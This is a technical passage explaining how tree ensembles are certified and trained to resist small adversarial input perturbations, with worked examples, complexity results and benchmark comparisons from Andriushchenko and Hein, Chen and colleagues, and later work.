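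The same calculation can find r* itself. As ε grows, the worst margin changes only at radii where the ball reaches another threshold, so it has at most T + 1 different values. Andriushchenko and Hein compute it at each of these radii, smallest first, and stop when the prediction flips. This takes O(T² log T) time in the worst case. The worst margin never rises as ε grows, so a binary search over the sorted radii would also find r*, and would be faster.

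For an ensemble of 83 stumps that separates handwritten 2s from 6s, the exact check at one ε took 48 milliseconds for all 1,990 test images, while a general-purpose MILP solver took 14.5 seconds. On cod-rna, a dataset of RNA sequences with eight features and 271,617 test inputs, the exact check took 69 milliseconds and the MILP solver took 6.5 minutes.

### Deeper trees: one search per tree

T3 does not separate by feature. Its question about x1 matters only when x2 is above 0.6, so the worst value of x1 depends on the value of x2. For trees like this, Andriushchenko and Hein use the fact that the minimum of a sum is at least the sum of the minima:

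min over δ of [y·f1(x + δ) + … + y·fT(x + δ)] ≥ [min over δ of y·f1(x + δ)] + … + [min over δ of y·fT(x + δ)]

Each tree's value anywhere in the ball is at least that tree's minimum over the ball, so the sum of these minima is a lower bound on the ensemble's total. This sum is the tree-wise bound. If it is positive, x is robust; otherwise, x may or may not be robust.

To find one tree's minimum, the algorithm walks down from the root and compares each threshold it reaches with the ball. It follows one branch if the whole ball lies on that side of the threshold, and both branches otherwise. It returns the lowest leaf value it reaches. Because it visits each leaf at most once, the total time is linear in the number of leaves in the ensemble.

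For the running example at ε = 0.2, the tree-wise bound is −1 − 1 − 0.5 = −2.5, which is also the lower end of the range VoTE computes before splitting the ball. The true worst margin is 0.5, so the input is robust, but the bound can't prove it.

The whole gap of 3 comes from T1 and T2. Splitting their sum by feature gives the exact value, 1, while splitting it by tree gives −2, because the tree-wise bound adds the −1 leaves of both stumps even though no input reaches both.

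At ε = 0.1, only T2 can reach a bad leaf, and the bound is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. For any larger ε, the bound falls to −2.5 or lower. The certified radius is therefore 0.1, a third of the true r* of 0.3.

With several classes, the algorithm repeats the calculation for each rival class.

### Boosting against the worst case

Boosting adds one tree at a time to reduce a loss on the training data. Andriushchenko and Hein use the exponential loss, exp(−margin), which is small for confident correct predictions and large for confident wrong ones. Their robust version replaces the margin at each training input with the smallest margin in the ball around it. Because the loss falls as the margin rises, this gives the highest loss in the ball.

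For stumps, the sweep gives this loss exactly. For deeper trees, the tree-wise bound gives an upper limit on it. If B is the tree-wise bound of the existing ensemble at a training input, and m is the lowest margin that the new tree alone can reach in the ball, the limit is

exp(−(B + m)) = exp(−B) · exp(−m).

B does not depend on the new tree, so the algorithm computes it once per input and uses exp(−B) as a weight. Inputs that the current ensemble can't certify have weights of at least 1, so they have more influence on the next tree.

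#### Choosing the leaf values

Suppose a new split has its threshold at 0.5 and ε is 0.1. Training inputs below 0.4 always go left and inputs above 0.6 always go right, but an attacker can send an input between 0.4 and 0.6 either way. Take twelve inputs with equal weights of 1:

- below 0.4: four with label −1 and one with label +1
- above 0.6: four with label +1 and one with label −1
- near the threshold: one with label −1 at 0.45 and one with label +1 at 0.55

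For the exponential loss, the best value for a leaf is half the logarithm of the ratio of positive to negative weight in it. An ordinary stump has five negatives and one positive on the left, and the reverse on the right, so its leaf values are −0.80 and +0.80. The split lowers the ordinary loss from 12 to 8.9. But an attacker can push the two inputs near the threshold to the wrong sides, which raises the loss to 12.5, higher than it would be without the split.

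The robust version counts each of those two inputs on the wrong side of the split from the start. Each leaf then has four inputs of one label and two of the other, and the best values are −0.35 and +0.35. The worst-case loss is 11.3, an improvement on 12. The split is the same, but the leaf values are less than half as large.

Which side is worse for an input depends on which leaf has the higher value, which isn't known in advance. The algorithm therefore solves the problem twice, once with the right leaf's value at least as high as the left's and once with it lower, and keeps the result with the smaller loss. In each case the assignment of inputs to sides is fixed, and the exponential loss gives simple formulas for the leaf values.

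This finds the best pair of leaf values because the worst-case loss is convex in them, so any local minimum is also a global one. For each training input, the worst margin is the minimum of several linear functions of the leaf values, so it is concave. A convex, decreasing loss applied to a concave function is convex, and a sum of convex functions is convex.

If all the inputs in a leaf have the same label, the leaf's best value is infinite. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore limit leaf values to between −1 and 1, which they found also helped regularise the model.

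#### Choosing the thresholds

As a threshold moves along a feature, the worst-case loss changes only when the threshold enters or leaves the interval within ε of some training input. The algorithm therefore only has to try thresholds just outside the two ends of each interval, at most 2n for n inputs. If several neighbouring thresholds tie, it takes the middle of the tied range to leave room on both sides.

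Evaluating each candidate threshold takes a pass over the training inputs, so the time grows as O(n²) for each feature. Ordinary boosting in XGBoost takes O(n log n) because, after sorting the inputs, it can update running totals as the threshold moves. Training stumps on the exact worst-case loss takes O(n² T log T), since an attacker who moves one feature affects the outputs of the new stump and all earlier stumps on that feature together.

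#### Growing and pruning a tree

The algorithm grows a deeper tree greedily, one split at a time. An input that an attacker can push to either side of a split goes into both branches, so one training input can influence splits in many parts of the tree. Unlike in an ordinary tree, a split that improves an input's worst leaf within one branch may not improve the whole tree, because the input's worst leaf overall may be in another branch.

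After growing a tree, the algorithm prunes it from the leaves upwards, checking the bound on the worst-case training loss for the whole tree. At most, pruning reduces the tree to its root, a stump fitted to all the training inputs at once. Every new tree therefore lowers the bound, as long as some stump can still lower it.

The guarantee also holds with shrinkage, which multiplies each new tree by a factor α between 0 and 1 to make learning more gradual. Because the loss bound is convex in the leaf values, the bound with the shrunken tree is at most α times the bound with the full tree plus 1 − α times the bound without the tree. This weighted average is lower than the bound without the tree.

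The exponential loss is at least 1 whenever the margin is zero or negative. The average of the loss bound over the training set is therefore an upper limit on the share of training inputs that the model misclassifies or that the tree-wise bound cannot certify. This guarantee does not extend to new inputs, so Andriushchenko and Hein set aside 20% of the training data and used it to choose how many trees to keep.

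### Robust splitting without a guarantee

A few months earlier, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), some of whom also worked on the 2019 verification paper, had proposed a faster way to train robust trees. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* changes only the score that a tree-growing algorithm uses to compare splits. The new score is the lowest ordinary score that an attacker can cause by moving training inputs across the split's threshold.

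Computing this score exactly is NP-hard in general. If m inputs lie within ε of the threshold, an attacker can distribute them between the two sides in 2^m ways, and the score depends on the worst one. Andriushchenko and Hein solve an easier problem, in which the leaf values are fixed before the attacker moves the inputs, so the worst side for each input doesn't depend on where the others go. In the score of Chen and colleagues, the leaf values adjust to all the inputs together after the attacker moves them, so the most harmful move for one input depends on the others.

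For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues check only four cases: no inputs move, all inputs near the threshold go left, all go right, or all swap sides. They use the lowest of the four scores to approximate the true minimum. With two inputs near the threshold, as in the example with twelve inputs, the four cases cover every possibility. With ten, there are 1,024 possibilities, and the true minimum may be lower than all four scores, so a split can look more robust than it is. The score also treats the outputs of earlier trees as constants, although a real attack would change them too.

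This approximation is fast because the four cases take constant time per threshold, and it leaves the rest of XGBoost unchanged. For single trees that use information gain, which measures how well a split separates the classes, Chen and colleagues use a different approximation. It moves inputs so that the left branch receives nearly the same fraction of each class, because a split that divides both classes in the same proportion has no information gain.

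Both 2019 training methods change how the trees grow. Earlier, Kantchelian and colleagues instead added attacked images to the training data in each boosting round, but this made their model easier to fool with small ℓ∞ shifts. Chen and colleagues suggest this failed because attacks found in late rounds influence only the later trees, while the fragile early trees stay in the ensemble.

Chen and colleagues tested their own method on the same task with the same number of trees, though the robust trees were six levels deep and the ordinary ones four. The r* averaged over 100 test images of 2s and 6s rose from 0.064 to 0.315, while accuracy barely changed, from 99.8% to 99.7%. The gain was smaller on cod-rna, where the average r* rose from 0.034 to 0.054 and accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%. These r* values come from an exact solver, which timed out on the largest datasets. There, Chen and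 colleagues had to rely on an attack, which can overstate robustness. For the ordinary model of 2s and 6s, the attack gave an average distance of 0.168, more than twice the true value of 0.064.

According to Ecosyste.ms' *robusttrees* page, the code assumes that no feature values are missing, because the size of a change from "missing" to a number isn't clearly defined. This limits its use on tabular data with missing values.

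Later methods removed some of the approximation. *Treant* (2019) fixes the feature and threshold, then numerically solves for the leaf values under the worst attack. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) introduced GROOT, which finds the attacker's exact best move when the score is Gini impurity, another common measure of how mixed the classes are.

### How robust the trained models were

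Andriushchenko and Hein compared the training methods on eight two-class datasets and computed the exact robust test error for every model. The table gives their results at ε = 0.3 for two of the datasets, breast-cancer (a small medical dataset with ten features) and MNIST 2-6 (handwritten 2s and 6s). The deeper trees all have depth 4. The "Bound" column gives the tree-wise bound on the robust error, and all errors are in percent.

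| Model | Breast-cancer: test error | Exact robust error | Bound | MNIST 2-6: test error | Exact robust error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps, ordinary | 2.9 | 98.5 | 100 | 1.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Stumps, robust splitting | 8.8 | 16.8 | – | 2.8 | 13.9 | – |
| Stumps, robust boosting, exact loss | 5.1 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 3.0 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Stumps, robust boosting, loss bound | 4.4 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 3.0 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
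| Trees, ordinary | 0.7 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 0.4 | 89.6 | 100 |
| Trees, trained on attacked inputs | 0.0 | 27.0 | 27.0 | 2.3 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Trees, robust splitting | 0.7 | 13.1 | – | 0.5 | 6.9 | – |
| Trees, robust boosting | 0.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 4.1 |

Ordinary training produced accurate models with almost no robustness at this radius. Robust boosting had a lower robust error than robust splitting on all eight datasets for trees and on seven of the eight for stumps. The breast-cancer test set has only 137 inputs, so the difference between 13.1% and 6.6% is nine inputs. MNIST 2-6 is better evidence because the difference between 6.9% and 3.8% is about 60 of the 1,990 images.

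For stumps, training on the exact worst-case loss was almost no better than training on the tree-wise bound, and training on the bound was about four times faster on average. This is reassuring for deeper trees, where an exact loss isn't practical.

Training on attacked inputs helped, but less than either robust method. In each round, half the training data consisted of inputs found by a random search that moves features by up to ε and keeps changes that lower the margin. With neural networks, this kind of training usually gives better accuracy and stronger resistance to known attacks than methods with a provable guarantee. Andriushchenko and Hein attribute the opposite result for trees to the quality of their bound. An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and there is little reason to minimise that when a tight upper bound is just as easy to compute.

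Robust training often reduced accuracy somewhat. On diabetes, a medical dataset with eight features, robust boosting lowered the robust error of the trees from 55.2% to 35.7% at ε = 0.05 but raised the ordinary test error from 22.7% to 27.3%. Chen and colleagues had used ε = 0.2 on this dataset. Andriushchenko and Hein chose a smaller value so that a robust model could still be reasonably accurate.

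A later comparison by another group, *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, supports this ranking and also shows the practical effect of the O(n²) complexity. It tests robustly boosted stumps and boosted trees with robust splitting on six datasets, none with more than 10,000 samples. The stumps had higher robust accuracy (the share of test inputs classified correctly throughout the ball) on four datasets, robust splitting had higher robust accuracy on one, and the two methods tied on one.

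The largest gap was on a payment-fraud dataset, with an ε of only 0.00015. Robust accuracy was 3% for ordinary boosted trees, 41% for robust splitting and 78% for the robust stumps. But the stumps took 47 minutes to train, compared with three seconds for robust splitting. A random forest trained with GROOT reached 76% in under three seconds, about a thousandth of the stumps' training time.

### 12.5% or 15.8%

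The best-known result from Andriushchenko and Hein is a robust test error of 12.5% on all ten digits of MNIST at ε = 0.3. This is the exact robust error, computed with a MILP feasibility check that took 5.5 days. Their fast method, the tree-wise bound, gives 15.8% for the same model in 4.6 seconds.

| Dataset | ε | Exact robust error | Time | Tree-wise bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 12.5% | 5.5 days | 15.8% | 4.6 seconds |
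| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 23.2% | 3.3 days | 25.9% | 4.2 seconds |

The confusion starts in the paper, whose abstract gives the exact figures, 12.5% and 23.2%, straight after describing the fast bound. The paper's comparison with neural networks also lists them as upper bounds, which is correct because an exact value is also an upper bound. But the fast method can only prove 15.8% and 25.9%. On MNIST, the difference is about 330 of the 10,000 test images, which are robust but can't be certified by the bound.

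The gap is much wider here than on the two-class tasks, where it was at most 0.5 percentage points for the robustly boosted trees of depth 4. One likely reason is that these trees could be up to 30 levels deep. Another is that Andriushchenko and Hein trained a separate ensemble for each digit against all the others, using a separate worst-case perturbation for each ensemble. Certification has to compare two ensembles at the same perturbed input, which the training did not directly optimise.

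Robust splitting did much worse on these datasets, with exact robust errors of 31.2% on MNIST and 65.1% on Fashion-MNIST. However, its trees had depth 8, and Andriushchenko and Hein acknowledge that the difference in depth may explain part of the gap.

### When the tree-wise bound is tight

For the ordinary trees on MNIST 2-6, the exact robust error is 89.6%, but the tree-wise bound gives 100%. About 10% of the images are robust, and the bound certifies none of them. For the robustly boosted trees, the exact robust error is 3.8% and the bound gives 4.1%.

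The positions of the thresholds explain much of this. More than 80% of MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and ordinary training puts most thresholds close to these values, so a shift of 0.3 brings many leaves of each tree within reach. The bound adds up the values of the trees' worst leaves even though these leaves often need contradictory pixel values, as with T1 and T2.

Robust boosting puts almost all thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7. A black pixel can rise only to 0.3 and a white one can fall only to 0.7, so most split tests have the same result throughout the ball. If every test on a tree's path has a fixed result, the tree gives the same value throughout the ball and adds nothing to the gap between the bound and the true worst margin. The gap can come only from trees that can reach more than one leaf and whose worst leaves cannot all be reached by the same input.

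The training loss also penalizes such conflicts directly, because it is computed from the bound. Even when no single input can reach the worst leaves of both trees, the loss counts both leaves, which favors choosing different trees. This probably excludes some models that are robust but hard to certify.

Depth matters too. The table gives Andriushchenko and Hein's results on diabetes, at ε = 0.05, for models of different depths.

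| Depth | Ordinary: exact | Ordinary: bound | Robust boosting: exact | Robust boosting: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.5% | 56.5% | 33.1% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 44.8% | 45.5% | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| 4 | 55.2% | 61.7% | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| 8 | 83.1% | 91.6% | 35.7% | 35.7% |

With ordinary training, the gap was at most 2 percentage points for stumps and depth-2 trees, but 6.5 points at depth 4 and 8.5 at depth 8. With robust boosting, there was no gap at any depth, but the test set has only 154 inputs and could easily miss a rare failure of the bound.

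The bound is therefore most useful for models trained with it in mind. It may certify very little for an ensemble trained in the ordinary way, and the low figure then reflects the looseness of the bound more than a lack of robustness in the model. Even for robust models, the method does not guarantee that the bound is exact. Guaranteeing exactness requires an extra condition on how the thresholds in different trees relate to each other, which later work builds into training.

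### The comparison with neural networks

In 2019 the robustly boosted trees could compete with neural networks trained to be certifiable. Andriushchenko and Hein used image datasets for this comparison only because the neural-network literature had no standard tabular benchmarks. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1, the trees had the lowest robust error in the comparison, 23.2%, and the best network had 30.7%. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the trees had a lower error, at 12.5%, than two of the three networks, but a network by Gowal and colleagues reached 8.05%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the trees had 74.7% and the best network had 68.0%.

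The best network on both datasets used interval bound propagation, which resembles the tree-wise bound. It computes a range for each unit, layer by layer, and ignores that the units all depend on the same input. The bounds are loose on ordinary networks but work well as a training target.

Networks have since moved further ahead on the two benchmarks where they already led. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports a certified accuracy of 93.98% on MNIST at ε = 0.3, which means a robust error of at most 6.02%, about half that of the 2019 trees. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the paper's network has a robust error of at most 64.2%. SortNet, an older network that limits how much its output can change for a given shift of the input, has 59.6%. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes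 networks with this kind of limit as the undisputed leaders at that radius.

Melis and colleagues did not test on Fashion-MNIST, so their results don't show whether trees still outperform the other models there. Image benchmarks also don't settle which kind of model is better for tabular data. Trees that test single pixels are poorly suited to images. Andriushchenko and Hein point out that shifting the traffic signs in another of their datasets by a few pixels would ruin their models' accuracy.

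Trees trained on attacked inputs were far easier to certify than comparable networks. On MNIST 2-6, the tree-wise bound for these trees was within a percentage point of the exact robust error. Melis and colleagues also trained networks on attacked images. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, one of these networks withstood a strong set of attacks on 93.8% of the test images, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds.

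## Merging leaf boxes across trees

The tree-wise bound fails on the running example because it adds the −1 leaves of T1 and T2, which no input can reach together. Checking the two trees together is enough to rule out this pair. In their 2019 verification paper, Chen and colleagues apply this idea by combining a few trees at a time exactly, then adding up the worst value of each group to get a bound. Larger groups take longer but usually give a tighter bound, and a single group containing every tree gives the exact answer.

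### The overlap graph

Chen and colleagues describe the problem as a graph. Its nodes are the leaves whose boxes intersect the ℓ∞ ball, and an edge joins two leaves if their boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so edges only join leaves of different trees.

In the running example at ε = 0.2, only T3's −3 leaf drops out, which leaves seven nodes:

| Node | Tree | Value | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
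| A | T1 | +2 | x1 ≤ 0.6 |
| B | T1 | −1 | x1 > 0.6 |
| C | T2 | −1 | x1 ≤ 0.4 |
| D | T2 | +2 | x1 > 0.4 |
| E | T3 | +1 | 0.2 < x2 ≤ 0.6 |
| F | T3 | −0.5 | x1 ≤ 0.4, x2 > 0.6 |
| G | T3 | +0.5 | x1 > 0.4, x2 > 0.6 |

Of the 16 pairs of leaves from different trees, 12 overlap. The other four pairs, B–C, B–F, C–G and D–F, have no edge because the two leaves have disjoint ranges for x1.

A clique is a set of nodes in which every pair has an edge. A clique can contain at most one leaf from each tree, so the largest possible cliques have K nodes. This graph has six cliques of three nodes: ACE, ACF, ADE, ADG, BDE and BDG. The leaf values in each clique sum to 2, 0.5, 5, 4.5, 2 and 1.5 respectively, which are the margins of the six leaf configurations that the ball touches. The smallest, 0.5, is the exact worst margin.

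### Why checking pairs is enough

An edge guarantees only that two leaf boxes share a point. A leaf configuration requires one point that lies in all K boxes and, here, also in the ball. For shapes in general, pairwise overlap does not guarantee a point common to all of them. For example, the regions x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 0 and x1 + x2 > 0 overlap in pairs, but no point lies in all three.

If every two axis-aligned boxes in a finite collection overlap, then all of them share a point. The proof treats each feature separately, because two boxes overlap exactly when their intervals overlap in every feature.

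For each feature, let u be the smallest upper end among the intervals of the boxes and the ball. Every other interval overlaps the one that ends at u, so it contains some value no larger than u. It also ends no earlier than u, since u is the smallest upper end. So u lies in all the intervals. These values of u, one per feature, are the coordinates of a point that lies in every box and in the ball.

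For the clique ACF, the leaves' x1 intervals end at 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, and the ball's interval ends at 0.7, so u = 0.4. For x2, the leaves have no upper limit and the ball's interval ends at 0.7, so u = 0.7. The point (0.4, 0.7) reaches all three leaves, and its margin is 0.5.

Conversely, boxes that share a point overlap pairwise. Some input in the ball therefore reaches a given choice of one leaf per tree exactly when those leaves form a clique. Certifying x means showing that no K-node clique has leaf values that sum to zero or less.

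The intersection of several boxes is also a box. In each feature, it runs from the largest lower bound to the smallest upper bound. The merging algorithm relies on this to store a combination of leaves as one box with one value, the same form as a single leaf.

### How many combinations there can be

Chen and colleagues prove that exact verification of K trees, with at most n leaves each and d features, takes min{O(n^K), O((2Kn)^d)} time. Here n^K is the number of ways to pick one leaf from each tree. The second bound is smaller when there are many trees but few features.

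The second term also follows from the proof of the overlap lemma. Each leaf configuration contains a point whose every coordinate is the upper end of a leaf box or of the ball. With Kn leaves, there are at most Kn + 1 upper ends per feature, and so at most (Kn + 1)^d such points. Any point reaches exactly one leaf in each tree, so two different configurations cannot share a point, and there are at most (Kn + 1)^d configurations.

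Chen and colleagues take their slightly larger figure from graph theory. The boxicity of a graph is the smallest number of dimensions in which its nodes can be drawn as boxes that overlap exactly when the nodes share an edge. Chandran, Francis and Sivadasan show in *Geometric representation of graphs in low dimension using axis parallel boxes* that a graph with m nodes and boxicity d has O((2m)^d) maximal cliques. Finding such boxes for an arbitrary graph is hard, and even deciding whether two dimensions are enough is NP-complete. The leaves of a tree ensemble already define the boxes, so the verifier does not have to find them.

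The running time is polynomial in two cases. If the number of trees K is fixed, n^K is polynomial in n, however many features there are. If the number of features d is fixed, (2Kn)^d is polynomial in both K and n. Small trees alone do not guarantee polynomial time. The ensembles that Kantchelian and colleagues used to prove NP-completeness have four leaves per tree, but they have one tree for every clause of the logical formula and one feature for every variable.

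A polynomial bound can still be very large. One model that Chen and colleagues tested on the diabetes data has 20 trees of depth 5 and eight features. With 32 leaves per tree, n^K is about 10^30 and (2Kn)^d is about 7 × 10^24. An exact MILP solver needed 0.06 seconds per input on this model, so the worst case is a very poor predictor of the real running time.

The theorem leaves open whether a better algorithm could move K out of the exponent of n, with a running time such as 2^K · n². Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, give strong evidence against this. They study the closely related problem of deciding whether the prediction can change when some features keep their values and the others may take any value. They show that this problem, with the number of trees as the parameter, is as hard as deciding that a graph has no clique of k nodes.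 No known algorithm for the clique problem has an exponent that stays fixed as k grows, and most complexity theorists believe none exists.

Their result for binary features carries over to ℓ∞ balls. If every threshold is 0.5, the fixed features are 0 or 1, the free features are right beside 0.5, and ε = 0.1, then only the free features can cross a threshold.

Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, find the same hardness for several related problems. But for ensembles that decide by majority vote, the exponent can stay fixed if each tree has few leaves of one class, even if it has many of the other.

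Bassan and colleagues conclude from the theory that, in practice, a few deep trees are easier to analyse than many shallow ones. An ensemble with 10,240 leaves has 2^100 leaf combinations if it consists of ten trees of 1,024 leaves, and 2^3840 if it consists of 1,280 trees of eight leaves. Both are far too many to enumerate, so the comparison is of little use for models of realistic size. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the dataset.

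### Merging a few trees at a time

Chen and colleagues list every leaf configuration by merging the trees one at a time. They compare each leaf of the first tree with each leaf of the second and keep the nonempty intersections. Each intersection becomes a leaf of a new tree, and its value is the sum of the two original leaves' values. They then merge the new tree with the third tree in the same way, and so on. In the running example, merging T1 and T2 takes four comparisons and leaves three boxes. Merging these with T3's three remaining leaves takes nine comparisons and leaves the six configurations.

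The original VoTE algorithm finds the same configurations but follows one branch at a time, whereas this method holds the whole list in memory. Both can take exponential time. The multi-level algorithm avoids this by stopping early:

1. Fix ε and discard every leaf whose box misses the ball.
2. Divide the trees, in their given order, into groups of T.
3. Within each group, list all the joint boxes and add up their leaf values.
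4. Treat each group as one new tree, with the joint boxes as its leaves. About K/T trees remain.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the new trees until there have been L rounds, or levels.
6. Add up the lowest value in each remaining tree. If the sum is positive, x is robust at ε. Otherwise the answer is "unknown".

With L = 0, this is the tree-wise bound. Each further level raises the bound or leaves it unchanged, because a group's lowest total is never below the sum of its members' separate minima. After log_T K levels, rounded up, only one tree is left, and its lowest value is the exact worst margin. Stopping at any earlier level still gives a valid bound.

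The computation required rises steeply with each level. After L levels, one group covers T^L of the original trees. If each tree has ten leaves in the ball and T = 2, a group can have 100 joint boxes after one level, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. Contradictory leaves reduce these numbers by an amount that depends on how often the trees split on the same features.

In the running example at ε = 0.2, one level of merging with T = 2 combines T1 and T2 and leaves T3 unchanged. The merged tree has the value +1 for x1 ≤ 0.4, +4 between 0.4 and 0.6, and +1 above 0.6. Its minimum is +1 and T3's is −0.5, so the lower bound on the margin rises from −2.5 to 0.5. This equals the true worst-case margin and proves that x is robust.

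The same calculation holds for every ε below 0.3, because the ball does not reach T3's −3 leaf. At 0.3 it does, and the bound drops to 1 − 3 = −2. The certified radius is therefore 0.3, which equals r*, whereas the tree-wise bound could certify only 0.1.

This success depends on the order of the trees. The table shows the bound at ε = 0.2 for each choice of the first pair.

| Merged pair | Lowest joint value | Lowest value of the other tree | Bound |
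|---|---|---|---|
| T1 and T2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| T1 and T3 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| T2 and T3 | −1.5 | −1 | −2.5 |

Merging T2 with T3 does not improve the bound, because their worst leaves, C and F, overlap. The main contradiction is between leaf B of T1 and leaf C of T2, and those trees stay in separate groups. Merging T1 with T3 rules out combining B with F but still allows B with C. The algorithm groups neighbouring trees without checking which pairs conflict most, so reordering the same ensemble can change the certified radius.

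### A bound along paths

The last step of the algorithm ignores all edges between groups. Chen and colleagues also give a version that uses some of them. It puts the trees in order and considers only paths that follow edges from the first tree to the last, visiting one leaf in each. Every K-node clique forms such a path, so the lowest sum along any of these paths is a lower bound on the worst margin.

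Dynamic programming finds this minimum without listing the paths. For each leaf, the algorithm stores the lowest sum of any path that ends there. This sum is the leaf's own value plus the smallest stored sum among the leaves of the previous tree that overlap it.

With the order T1, T2, T3 and ε = 0.2, the stored sums for A and B are their own values, +2 and −1. C overlaps only A, so its sum is −1 + 2 = 1. D overlaps both, and B has the smaller sum, so D gets 2 − 1 = 1. In T3, E gets 1 + 1 = 2. F can follow only C and gets −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, while G can follow only D and gets 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The bound is 0.5, which again matches the exact answer without any merging.

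The order of the trees also affects the bound, because only leaves in neighbouring trees are compared. With the order T1, T3, T2, the path B, E, C has a sum of −1 + 1 − 1 = −1. Each step follows an edge, but B and C are incompatible, which goes undetected because T1 and T2 are not neighbours in this order. The resulting bound of −1 is tighter than the tree-wise bound of −2.5 but still fails to certify x.

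The path bound can replace the simple sum after any number of merging levels. In the experiments, using it was sometimes a better use of time than merging another level. For a robustly trained MNIST model, one level followed by the path bound gave an average certified radius of 0.264 in 7.7 seconds per input. Two levels with the simple sum gave 0.253 in 12.6 seconds. The path bound helped less for the ordinary model on HIGGS, a dataset of simulated particle collisions. With the same merging, it raised the radius only from 0.0022 to 0.0023 and took 17 times as long as the simple sum.

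### Several classes and other regions

For a model with several classes, the algorithm compares the true class with each of the others separately and takes the smallest resulting radius as the certified radius.

Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024), in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles*, argue that comparing two classes at a time can give wrong results. They prove this for targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants the model to predict one particular class. That class must beat all the others at the same input, which separate comparisons cannot establish. They give the example of a small three-class forest in which class 0 beats class 1 only for heights below 200 and beats class 2 only for heights of 200 or more. The forest never predicts class 0, even though class 0 can win each comparison separately.

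On six real datasets, the pairwise method left 7% to 30% of the targeted questions undecided for boosted trees and 9% to 27% for random forests. These undecided cases do not undermine the radii that Chen and colleagues report, which concern whether the prediction can change at all. Leaving ties aside, it changes exactly when some rival class outscores the true class. The pairwise radius is also safe for a targeted attack, because the target class must outscore the true class to win.

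The overlap lemma holds for any box around x, not only a cube, so the same algorithm can let one feature vary over its whole range while the others stay fixed. Chen and colleagues count a feature as unimportant for an input if varying it this way cannot change the prediction. They tested every pixel of some MNIST images. The ordinary model had some pixels where a small change might be enough to alter the prediction, and the robustly trained model was less sensitive.

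Features that count as unimportant may still be unsafe to ignore, because they can flip the prediction together. In the running example, neither feature can flip the prediction alone, so both would count as unimportant, but moving both by 0.3 flips it. To rule this out, the verifier has to let the whole set of features vary at once, which is the problem Bassan and colleagues showed is hard.

### How close the certified radius came to r*

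Chen and colleagues tested boosted ensembles on nine datasets, with features scaled to [0, 1]. The table gives their results for ordinary training, with the simple sum used in the last step. The trees have depth 8, except those for breast-cancer (6), diabetes (5) and MNIST 2-6 (4). The last two columns give the ratio of the certified radius to r*, first for merging and then for a linear relaxation of the MILP.

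| Dataset | Features | Trees | T, L | r* | Certified radius | Merging ÷ r* | Relaxation ÷ r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 10 | 4 | 2, 1 | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| covtype | 54 | 80 | 2, 3 | 0.028* | 0.022 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| diabetes | 8 | 20 | 3, 2 | 0.049 | 0.042 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 200 | 2, 1 | 0.014* | 0.012 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| HIGGS | 28 | 300 | 4, 1 | 0.0028* | 0.0022 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
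| ijcnn1 | 22 | 60 | 2, 2 | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| MNIST | 784 | 200 | 2, 2 | 0.011* | 0.011 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| webspam | 254 | 100 | 2, 1 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| MNIST 2-6 | 784 | 1,000 | 4, 1 | 0.057 | 0.046 | 0.81 | 0.28 |

Merging trees in groups of at most nine was enough to certify between two thirds and all of the average r*. The ratio was lowest on webspam, where the algorithm merged trees only in pairs.

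An asterisk marks a value of r* that averages only 50 inputs, because the MILP solver was too slow for more. The certified radii average 500 inputs, so the ratios in those four rows compare different samples. The 1.00 for MNIST, for instance, doesn't show that the bound was exact on every image. (Breast-cancer and diabetes have only 137 and 154 test inputs, so their averages presumably cover fewer than 500.)

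Chen and colleagues repeated the tests on models trained with their robust splitting method. The ratio rose on all five datasets without an asterisk, from 0.81 to 0.98 on MNIST 2-6, from 0.86 to 0.97 on diabetes, from 0.66 to 0.73 on webspam, and slightly on the other two. Andriushchenko and Hein also found that the tree-wise bound was tighter after robust training. The ratio fell on the four datasets with an asterisk, most on covtype, from 0.79 to 0.70. These four are among the larger problems, but the mismatched samples make it hard to tell whether the bound really got looser.

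Further tests on two 20-tree models, for diabetes and ijcnn1, varied T from 2 to 4 and L from 1 to 6. The certified radius rose towards r* with each level, as the theory requires. With 20 trees, merging in pairs becomes exact at the fifth level, and merging in threes or fours at the third.

### The linear relaxation

The linear relaxation of the MILP, which allows fractional values for the binary variables, also gives a lower bound on r*, as merging does. In the running example, the relaxation gives a bound of 0.14 and merging gives 0.3.

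On the nine ordinary models, the relaxation certified between 13% and 31% of r*. It was nearly as slow as the exact solver on several of the large models, taking 50 minutes per input on HIGGS, compared with 68 for the MILP. Merging gave tighter bounds and ran faster on every dataset.

Bounds this loose can mislead anyone who uses them to compare models. On HIGGS, robust training tripled the average r*, from 0.0028 to 0.0084, but the relaxation's radius fell from 0.00035 to 0.00031, so the relaxation alone would make the more robust model look slightly worse. The merging bound rose from 0.0022 to 0.0063, nearly the same factor as r*.

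### How much faster it was

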